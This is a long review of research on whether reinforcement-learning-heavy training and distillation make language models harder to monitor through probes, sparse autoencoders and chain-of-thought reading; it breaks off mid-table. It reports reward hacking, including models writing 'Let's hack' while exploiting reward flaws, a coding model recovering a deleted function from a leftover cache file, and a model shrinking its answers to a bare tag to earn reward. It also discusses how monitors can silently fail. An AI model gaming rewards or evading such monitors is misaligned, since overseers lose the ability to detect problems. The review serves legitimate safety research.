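# Will changes in how AI models are trained make them easier or harder to read?

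## Two ways to read a model, and how training is changing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well, so nobody writes its rules by hand or documents what each weight does. Interpretability research tries to work out what the network is doing. Researchers have two kinds of evidence: the numbers a model computes while producing an output, and the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer or act.

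Developers rely on this evidence for safety. An automated monitor can scan an agent's reasoning for a plan to cheat on its tests, and a small classifier attached to the model's internals can flag a dangerous request. Such checks work only while the reasoning and internals mean what they meant when researchers calibrated the checks. Researchers developed most of these methods on models trained mainly to predict human text, but laboratories now put much of their effort into training that rewards a model for getting results. If that training changes how a model stores information or words its reasoning, a check may keep reporting no problems after it has lost the ability to detect them. Developers could also use training to make models easier to read, by rewarding readable reasoning.

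### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Nearly all frontier models use the transformer architecture, which passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a large model the vector has thousands of entries, and a single entry rarely means anything alone. But a recognisable concept often corresponds to a direction in this vector space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and they call the way a model encodes a piece of information a representation of that information. The idea that concepts are directions is a working assumption that has held up well, but models may encode some things differently, and tools that search for directions would miss them.

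The simplest of these tools is the linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input, or of the model's own state, from an activation. For example, researchers might want to detect false statements using a model whose activations hold only two numbers, x and y. They would run a few thousand labelled statements through the model, record the activation for each, and fit a formula that separates the false statements from the true ones, such as 1.5x − 0.5y − 1. The result is a score, which a standard function converts to a probability that the statement is false. A false statement with the activation (2, −1) scores 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, or 92%. A true statement at (0.2, 1) scores −1.2, or 23%.

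Suppose that further training leaves the model just as good at separating true from false but swaps the two coordinates, so that the same statements land at (−1, 2) and (1, 0.2). The old probe gives the false statement 3% and the true one 60%. It is wrong about both, and its output gives no sign of the error. If researchers fit a new probe to fresh activations, they get −0.5x + 1.5y − 1, which restores the original scores exactly. This kind of change in how a model encodes the same concept is called representational drift. Real drift is messier than a swap of two numbers, and researchers can only find out how messy by measuring it.

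A probe has limits even when nothing drifts. High accuracy shows that information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe also detects only what its builders thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to find out what else a model's activations represent. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on many activations, usually from one layer of one model. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and its training penalises both rebuilding errors and the use of many features at once. Say the dictionary for the two-number model holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), or it could be 2 times (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the second because it uses only one feature. Researchers then label that feature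 by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. Because the dictionary is fitted to one model, they may have to train and label a new dictionary for another model, which takes far more work than refitting a probe.

### The chain of thought

Reasoning text, known as the chain of thought (CoT), looks like much easier evidence because anyone can read it. The best reason to take it seriously lies in the model's architecture, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains. Inside a transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones. A result computed in a late layer can get back to the early layers only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of the input for the next step. A calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to use the written text as working memory at some point.

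On hard tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning to finish. On easier ones it may do so anyway, as a tendency left over from training, and Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring less robust when it relies on this tendency alone. In practice, the written reasoning has been informative. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward or sabotage a task often state that intention in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

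Even so, the chain of thought can differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model can add two small numbers within its layers and then write out the carrying procedure taught in schools, whether or not it did anything like carrying. It may also leave out some of the reasoning that matters. A model could conceivably use ordinary words with meanings that no reader could decode, though Korbak and colleagues think pretraining on human language makes this unlikely by default in current models. Researchers therefore ask how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict properties of the model's behaviour, which they call CoT monitorability. An incomplete chain of thought can still allow good predictions.

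### What each stage of training rewards

The standard pipeline begins with pretraining. Given a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the average, called the pretraining loss, as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. Text or activations are legible if a person or a standard tool can recover what they mean. The formula doesn't reward legibility, but the text being predicted is mostly human writing. Encoding the distinctions that people draw should help a model predict that writing, and the model's own text comes out in human language. Pretraining produces the base model,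 and any model that developers make by training it further is a successor.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model is again trained to predict, this time on example outputs that the developers want it to imitate. Legibility at this stage depends on the examples. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small replica of the whole pipeline in chess, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on human games, then fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces that listed possible continuations from a position. The traces consisted of chess moves with no natural language, so hardly anyone could follow them except a chess player with the key to the notation.

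Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to earn a high score rather than to imitate text. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI took the score from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers human raters would prefer. People read the answers, so clarity had some influence on the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score. In the chess replica, the reward is 1 if every move the model plays matches the solution and 0 otherwise. The model makes several attempts at a puzzle, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average, including their reasoning, whether or not it is readable. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason from rewards for accuracy and format alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read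 and mixed languages.

Researchers disagree about how deeply RL changes a model, and the answer affects whether old tools should still work afterwards. If RL mostly makes a model choose more often what it already favoured, its internals probably don't reorganise much. Shen and colleagues found some evidence of this on easy puzzles, where RL amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. In the larger models, single-try accuracy rose while the chance of at least one success in 16 tries stayed nearly flat. On hard puzzles, however, RL also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted performance after RL well, so the final model's abilities still depended heavily on its base. These results all concern the behaviour of small models, and a change in behaviour is only indirect evidence of a change in activations.

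Laboratories now apply the same kind of reward to long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many turns. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, describes one such task in *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the announcement of its coding model. An agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model in training has to restore it, and the codebase's tests determine the reward. A single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model found workarounds. In one case it reverse-engineered the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature. Cursor's staff caught this with automated monitoring tools.

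A model can pass a test even if a person couldn't follow the text it wrote along the way. Some agent training also shapes that text for other purposes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes training an earlier model in the series to think as little as possible on easy problems, and to summarise its progress when it runs out of room for more text. Shorter reasoning leaves a monitor less to read. A summary could help the model finish the job without making sense to anyone else, although nothing in the announcement suggests that this happened.

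Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student imitates the teacher's finished text, as in SFT. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reports that recipes in 2026 often train many specialist models and then distil them into a single student, and lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use the method. The student picks up the teacher's way of writing, whether or not it is clear. Because training compares only outputs, the student can match the teacher's outputs while having quite different activations.

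Developers can also add terms to the training objective that encourage legibility. For Composer 2.5, Cursor combined the reward for the whole task with a distillation loss at particular points. When the model made a local mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, engineers inserted a hint into the context. They then trained the model to give probabilities without the hint that were closer to those it gave with the hint. They used this technique on both the model's communication and its coding style. An objective that combines several goals in this way is called an integrated objective. This one rewarded clearer communication, which is different from rewarding reasoning that reveals what the model is doing.

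Developers may also stop training models in separate stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares staged training with a unified approach that merges the stages, and reports that the unified approach was the most accurate on its generalisation tests at almost every compute budget. If developers adopt such methods, researchers may have no separate base model to build tools on in advance.

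### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Two years ago the later stages used a very small share of training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours and post-training (SFT and RL) took 5,000, under 0.2% of the total. In 2025 The Decoder, reporting on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, put typical reasoning training at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, when the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10^26.

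For some models the proportions have since reversed. Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model, and used more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic that attributes about 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to Cursor's own further training. That figure includes some continued pretraining, so RL alone must account for less.

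The broadest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Lambert's slides. Pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. If only pretraining, post-training and RL are counted, the share for post-training and RL rose from about 7% to almost 90%. The figures for later quarters are estimates, and the percentages cover all of the companies' compute, including experiments, rather than the training of any one model.

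*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a massive shift to RL afterwards. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, likewise attribute major capability gains to growing RL compute. Base models are still changing too, because pretraining has not stalled. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, which Kaplan discusses, both fall over time.

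RL's share of training has been rising, but that trend may not continue. In their chess replica, Shen and colleagues found that the optimal share of RL grew with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds instead that, in a simplified mathematical setting, the optimal share of RL first grows with the budget and then shrinks, and pretraining always receives the largest share. Neither study examines a frontier laboratory's pipeline, but the laboratories' recent spending looks more like the chess result.

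Compute is a crude measure of how much training changes a model internally. RL uses much of its compute to generate attempts, many of which teach the model little, and a very large run might change the weights less than a small round of fine-tuning. The figures show that RL, which has nothing built in that favors readable text, has become a large part of training, but finding out how it affects a given model requires examining that model.

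### The warning of 2025, and three questions

Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025, as this shift began. Its 41 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, and it framed the debate that followed. They argued that readable reasoning is an opportunity for safety but may be fragile. More outcome-based RL could let reasoning text drift away from ordinary language. Developers could make the reasoning less readable directly, by training it to be short or inoffensive, or indirectly, by training the final answers to please, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could also remove the need to reason in text. One such design, recurrent depth, passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, which allows longer calculations that don't appear in the text.

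The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them in decisions about training and release, reverting to an earlier version of a model if necessary. Its authors thought a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting if training the reasoning process directly made models better behaved. Their evidence for drift came mainly from earlier research on language models fine-tuned with outcome-based rewards, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how much of each kind of pressure would do serious harm.

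Their warning was about text, but a similar worry applies to activations, and in both cases "harder to read" can mean several things. The simplest is that the information is no longer there. In the two-number model, this would happen if training mapped true and false statements to the same activation, so no probe, old or new, could separate them. The equivalent in text is a model that drops a step from its chain of thought because it no longer needs to write it down, though the step may still be recoverable from the activations.

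Existing tools may need changes to read information that is still in the model. Swapping the coordinates removed no information, but the old probe stopped working. A monitor built to read English could fail in the same way on reasoning in an unfamiliar shorthand. Experiments often test only whether the information is still there or only whether the old tool can still read it. Researchers who refit their probe after every stage of training test the first, while those who keep using the original probe test the second, so the two groups can report opposite results about the same model and both be right.

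The tractability of interpretability, meaning how easily and reliably researchers can read a new model's internals, also depends on how much work it takes to build new tools. A linear probe needs labelled examples and little computing, while a sparse autoencoder needs a large training run of its own, after which its features must be labelled. Reading a model's text also takes continuing computing, and agent tasks increase the amount. Lambert reproduces a chart of one day's production training at Microsoft AI, in which the median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science. According to Lambert, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring chains of thought at about 20% of the computing it monitored, and that figure was for reasoning that a monitor could still read.

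## Small language models tracked through reinforcement learning

Researchers can directly measure how much reinforcement learning (RL) changes the internals of small open models. They run the training themselves, save copies of the model (checkpoints) during training, and compare each checkpoint's activations with those of the starting model. Several groups published such comparisons in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. The groups broadly agree that RL changes activations much less than supervised fine-tuning does, but some of their measurements show more change than their summaries suggest.

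### One dictionary for every checkpoint

If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint, the features are hard to compare, because feature 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the next. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a single SAE on activations from the starting model and all its checkpoints together, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track.

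Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Chinese model that had already been through instruction tuning, so "base model" here means the starting point for RL. They trained it on mathematics for 600 steps with GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares attempts within a group, as in the chess replica. An attempt earned the reward only if it gave the right number inside a required wrapper, either an answer tag or a box. They saved the model every 50 steps, for a total of 13 checkpoints including the start.

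For each problem, they recorded the activation x at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They rescaled it to x̃ = (x − μ)/s, where μ is the average of all the pooled activations and s is their typical size. The SAE then computed a sparse code z and a rebuilt activation x̂:

z = TopK(E·x̃ + b)

x̂ = D·z + c

The matrix E and the vector b give each of 12,288 features a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of 32 directions plus a constant vector c. After training the SAE, the researchers froze it and passed every checkpoint's activations through it, so each feature number referred to the same direction at every checkpoint.

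They defined a feature's drift as the change in its average strength over all the examples, from the start of training to the final step T:

Δ = ā(T) − ā(0)

Suppose a feature has strengths 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 on four prompts before RL, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 afterwards. Its average rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so its drift is +0.05. If the strengths had instead become 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, the drift would be zero, even though the feature now responds to the other two prompts.

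### What changed in the 1.5-billion-parameter model

About ten features accounted for most of the change at layer 27, close to the model's output. Du and colleagues also trained shared SAEs at other depths, and found that the largest drift of any feature grew from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Some growth with depth is unsurprising, because each layer adds its output to a running total, so late layers carry the changes from all earlier ones.

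The paper's appendix also lists drifts of +0.47 and +0.81 for a single feature in two GRPO runs, many times the supposed maximum of 0.060, and does not explain the difference in scale. The 0.060 figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much RL changed the model overall, though the comparison between layers may still hold because those figures come from one analysis. About 86% of the total strengthening happened before step 50, the first checkpoint after the start, so the checkpoints do not show whether most of it was "gradual", as the paper describes it.

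The features that grew stronger were mainly about layout. They responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of typeset formulas and the beginnings of new reasoning steps. Features for connecting phrases and for the things and units in a problem grew weaker. When the researchers searched instead for features that rose and fell with the reward during training, they again found mostly features for paragraph breaks, newlines and headings.

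To test whether these features caused the improvement, they steered the base model. At layer 27 they added the directions of the strengthened features, multiplied by a dose α, to the activation. They then graded each answer both with and without regard to its format. The best dose, α = 10, gave these results:

| | Base model | Base model with steering | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required wrapper | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
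| Correct answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Required wrapper present | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Steering matched or slightly exceeded RL on all three measures. The abstract says steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but the paper doesn't derive that number, and the table implies more than 100%. The published confidence intervals correspond to a test of about 120 problems, so the differences in the middle row could easily be chance. The other rows show a large effect. Random directions didn't produce the same peak. At twice the dose, the model gave no correct answers in the wrapper.

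This short run, then, mostly taught the model to present answers in a form the grader accepted. In one example, the base model correctly got 7 but left off the tag, while the RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to read activations after RL, because the main change could be described plainly using the dictionary. But it was an easy test, since learning only an answer format should require little other reorganisation inside the model.

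### How small is "small"?

Another measurement suggests the change may not be small. Du and colleagues compared the set of active features at each checkpoint with the set in the base model, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap fell from 1.0 to 0.716, meaning that about 28% of the combined features appeared in only one of the two sets, which they describe as turnover.

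The paper doesn't specify how the set of active features was counted, so it is unclear what the overlap means for a single prompt. If the 32 active features were compared prompt by prompt, an overlap of 0.716 means that about 27 of the 32 stayed and 5 were replaced. If the set included every feature that was active anywhere in the data, some features must have appeared or vanished across the whole dataset. That would be more striking, though rarely active features could account for much of it.

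The evidence is better described as showing "concentrated" change than "small" change, since replacing one active feature in six is not obviously small. Average drift can still be low, because a feature can gain on some prompts what it loses on others, as in the four-prompt example. TopK may also exaggerate the turnover, since a feature that moves from 33rd place to 32nd enters the set after a tiny change in score. Without a baseline, such as the overlap between two wordings of the same problem, we can't tell whether an overlap of 0.716 reflects a small change.

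The SAE also failed to account for 52% of the variance in the activations at the start and 54% at the end, so any change in that part went unmeasured. The researchers measured drift only at the last token of the prompt, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning as State Transition* that post-training has the least effect there. They trained probes on seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family to predict the correct answer from the activation before the model wrote any text. Post-training mostly raised the probes' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and by at most about 12, while the accuracy of written answers rose by up to 54. The activations shifted substantially as the model wrote its reasoning, and the content of that text caused much more of this shift than differences in the models' weights did.

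If a base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning process the same text in much the same way, a probe built on the base model has a fair chance of working on the trained version. But the trained version writes different text, which may produce activations unlike those used to build the probe.

Du and colleagues fitted their shared dictionary to the RL checkpoints as well as the base model, so it can't show whether a dictionary fitted only to the base model would have kept working after RL. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *SAEPO*. They trained an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B-Base's activations on web text, froze it, and trained the model with RL for 250 steps. They compared which features were active on identical text before and after RL. Of the 1,000 features most often active in the base model, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 after RL (a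 Jaccard overlap of 0.89 to 0.94).

Reconstruction got only slightly worse by the paper's measure, the cosine similarity between the real activation and the rebuilt one, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. On mathematics, it fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940. The change looks larger as an error, since the part of the activation that the SAE misses, roughly one minus the squared cosine, grew from about 8% to 12–13%, but most of the dictionary clearly still worked.

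Zhao and colleagues used this SAE to guide the RL itself, giving more credit to tokens whose features resembled those in correct solutions. That could have kept the model closer to the old dictionary than ordinary RL would have. Training the dictionary took 8.1 GPU-hours, so replacing it would have required little compute, but a frontier model would require far more.

### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

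In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an SFT model and an RL model from the same base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT model imitated worked solutions from a larger model, while the RL model learned only from whether its final answers were right. To compare all three models, they trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of several models from a single shared sparse code, using a separate set of directions for each model.

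The length of a feature's direction in each model shows how much that model uses it. The researchers divided each length by the feature's total length across the three models. A feature with lengths 1, 1 and 1 scores a third for each model and belongs to all of them. One with lengths 0.1, 0.1 and 1.8 scores 0.9 for the last model and is nearly exclusive to it.

SFT produced many features found almost exclusively in the SFT model, whereas RL produced few new features and mostly preserved existing ones. This pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and in simpler two-model comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers attribute the difference solely to the type of training, but they used a learning rate fifty times higher for SFT than for RL, so the result is best understood as a comparison between two typical training recipes.

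They also reported that RL keeps reordering its features. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Lists from neighbouring RL checkpoints shared almost no features until late in training, while the SFT lists were fairly stable. This finding is weaker because Shi and colleagues trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint, which brings back the numbering problem that Fixed-SAE Track was designed to avoid. Also, if RL creates hardly any distinctive features, the top 50 may differ so little from the rest that noise determines their order.

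In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the geometry of models' activations without using a dictionary. They found that RL preserved the global geometry (the overall arrangement of tokens relative to one another). The local geometry changed more. For each token, they listed the five tokens with the most similar activations and measured how much the lists from the two models being compared overlapped. After a prolonged RL run, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.455, so about three of the five neighbours stayed the same. In an SFT comparison, it was 0.052, or about half a neighbour.

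They also looked for the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, and scored how cleanly it matches individual coordinates. A score near 1 means that each coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other. A score near 0 means that each is a blend of many. They calculated it on reasoning text for hard mathematics problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects:

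| Starting model | Further training | Reasoning text | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL on mathematics | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL on mathematics | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B (PSR version) | RL on mathematics | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RL on mathematics | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on chat | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B (Polaris version) | RL on mathematics | 0.44 | 0.97 |
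| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Prolonged RL | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on a teacher's reasoning | 0.11 | 0.22 |

After prolonged RL, the score on reasoning text is 0.16, which doesn't support Chan and colleagues' description of the mapping as nearly one-to-one. On this measure, prolonged RL looks much more like SFT than like the milder RL runs. The score stays high on exam questions, so the change seems to affect mainly the kind of text that RL trained the model to write. This matters for monitoring because most of the text that a reasoning model's monitor processes is of that kind.

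Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that an old probe still works. Swapping the coordinates in the previous section's two-number model broke the probe, but would score 1 because the swap is a one-to-one mapping. Chan and colleagues therefore tested old probes directly. They trained probes to classify news articles by topic on one model's activations, then applied them unchanged to the other's. The probes transferred better after RL than after SFT. However, news topics are easy to classify, and a probe for something subtler, such as deception, might not transfer as well.

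Not every method finds that RL changes a model only slightly. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributes to its output. In three pairs of models of about 7 billion parameters, online RL generally made the connections stronger on average and spread activity across more of them. For one model, average strength rose by about 15% in one setting. These results are compatible with the other studies, because a model can keep the same features but route information between them differently. However, a researcher who had mapped the routes in the base model would need to check the map again after RL.

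### Few weights change, or seem to

Weight comparisons appear to support the idea that RL makes small edits. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. When they repeated two of the RL runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, they got nearly identical models.

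Much of this stability comes from how computers store the weights. Most models use a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding removes any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0004 in one step before its stored value changes, and RL's low learning rates keep most updates below this threshold. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of stored weights stay the same from one synchronisation to the next, even though the underlying update, in a more precise format, can change nearly all of them.

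Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test suited to bfloat16 and got lower figures, with 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. They still found that RL, unlike SFT, largely avoids changing the directions that dominate each weight matrix. Their lowest figures, 36% and 38%, came from two versions of the prolonged RL model, trained for over 3,000 steps. One of these versions is the model whose coordinates blended heavily in the geometry study.

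The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how activations change. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in almost every weight matrix, and the changes spanned nearly all the directions each matrix can represent. Such an update could in principle alter any feature. Different runs tend to change the same weights more often than expected by chance, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates from two RL runs were almost perpendicular. If so, knowing how one run changed a model is little help in predicting how the next one will.

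### Does RL elicit abilities or create them?

Du and colleagues review the dispute over whether RL draws out existing abilities or adds new ones. Some studies found that RL only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, and that even spurious rewards can raise accuracy. Others concluded that RL teaches correct reasoning and that long runs extend the range of problems a model can solve. The dispute matters for readability because a dictionary built on the base model can cover only the features that model has. If RL creates new features, including any with no human counterpart, researchers will need a new dictionary to find them.

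To test the first view, Du and colleagues used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They collected 29 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark that the RL model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. They then sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the base model. A single attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time on average, at least one of eight attempts succeeded for 78% of the problems, and at least one of 64 succeeded for all 29. So on these problems, RL made the model more reliable at something it could already do. But these problems were easy for the base model, so the result is only weak evidence about problems that a base model would solve once in a million attempts.

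Prompting produces a similar result on easy problems but not on harder ones. When the researchers showed the base model a few worked examples, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after RL. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. Worked examples recovered about 97% of RL's gain on the easier benchmark and 36% on the harder one.

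Longer training improved accuracy as well as formatting. The main run plateaued early because its schedule had reduced the learning rate towards zero. When Du and colleagues restarted from there and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers in any format reached 40.8%, against 30.0% for the base model, and 98.3% of answers had the wrapper. If this test also used about 120 problems, the accuracy gain is 13 problems and could partly be luck. They don't report how far the features drifted in this longer run, which would have been more informative than the drift in the main run.

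Some features did seem to do arithmetic. Removing them from the RL model cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Yet forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model raised its accuracy by only 6 percentage points, whereas RL raised it by about 34. The arithmetic features stayed active as the RL model wrote but faded in the base model. RL had apparently changed when the model used these features, which can't be seen from a list of them.

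Shi and colleagues had more success with a similar intervention. They looked at questions that only the RL model answered correctly and found 50 features in one model and 16 in another that were more active after RL. Amplifying those features in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of the models' errors on these questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. This probably overstates the effect, because the base models had failed every test question and any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise their scores.

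*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a case outside mathematics, in which language models were trained by reward and punishment in a neutral maze. The researchers extracted a direction that tracks how well or badly a model is doing relative to its goals, and found that it had the same effects in the models before any maze training.

These results suggest that short RL runs are better described as eliciting existing abilities than as creating new ones, though longer runs and harder problems may still produce new abilities. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, in which RL brought out moves that had been almost absent before, support the same view. Du and colleagues planned to test directly for new features with a synthetic benchmark whose target features they would know in advance, but their paper reports no results from it.

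### How far the results extend to frontier models

The activation studies cover models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and most of their RL runs lasted hundreds of steps. Du and colleagues saw the same strengthening of formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of what the features cause were inconclusive at those sizes. Nearly all the training used mathematics problems with a single checkable answer.

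The evidence on larger models is about their weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86.0% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero matched those of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, after more than 8,000 steps of RL. They used a fixed numerical tolerance that Zhu and colleagues consider unreliable, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Zhu and colleagues' highest figure was 91.7%, for the largest model they examined, with 30 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues also noticed that larger models in the same family tend to keep more of their weights unchanged.

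Model size and training length may therefore have opposite effects. Larger models seem to need less change per weight, while longer runs change more weights. The one prolonged run with activation measurements also blended the coordinates on reasoning text. Frontier laboratories train large models for a long time, and results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't show which effect would be larger in those models.

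The tasks also differ. A short mathematics run rewards a correct number in the required format, and the features that grew stronger were mostly ones that help produce it. An agent that spends hours repairing a codebase has to plan, use tools and keep track of its progress, so RL may instead strengthen features for those activities, which are more relevant to safety than paragraph breaks. Even the small runs hinted at how reward can affect the text. In one of Du and colleagues' heavily trained models, the average answer to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to write a bare answer tag, which still earned the reward. Its answers to other problems stayed at their normal length.

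For a successor that has had only a short RL run, researchers can reasonably start with the base model's probes and dictionaries and check them on fresh activations. After a long run, they should expect to refit at least some of these tools, particularly those applied to reasoning text. Many production models have also been trained by distillation, and in Chan and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on a teacher's reasoning moved further from its base than any of the RL models did.

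## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the probes built for their base models

Distillation tends to change a model's activations more than a short run of reinforcement learning does, so it is a harder test for existing tools. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it also released several smaller distilled models. It made these by fine-tuning other developers' base models on 800,000 examples curated with R1, without a reinforcement learning stage. The original developers also offer instruction-tuned chat versions of the same base models, so each base model has two well-known successors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and checked whether they still worked on both successors.

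### One probe, two successors

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both classes contain the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so a keyword detector does poorly. For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the base model's activations at one layer, averaged them over the last eight tokens, and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. In each round of testing, Tsatsos used types of prompt that had been left out of training. Tsatsos then ran the successors on the same prompts and applied the unchanged probe to their activations. A second test used 1,319 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark that sound harmful but are benign, and 655 that are toxic.

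The results are AUC (area under the curve) values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose two unsafe prompts score 3 and 1, and two safe prompts score 2 and 0. The unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four unsafe-safe pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so the AUC stays the same if every score rises by the same amount.

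Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model (AUC on XSTest, OR-Bench) | Successor | Rotation | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878, 0.747) | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
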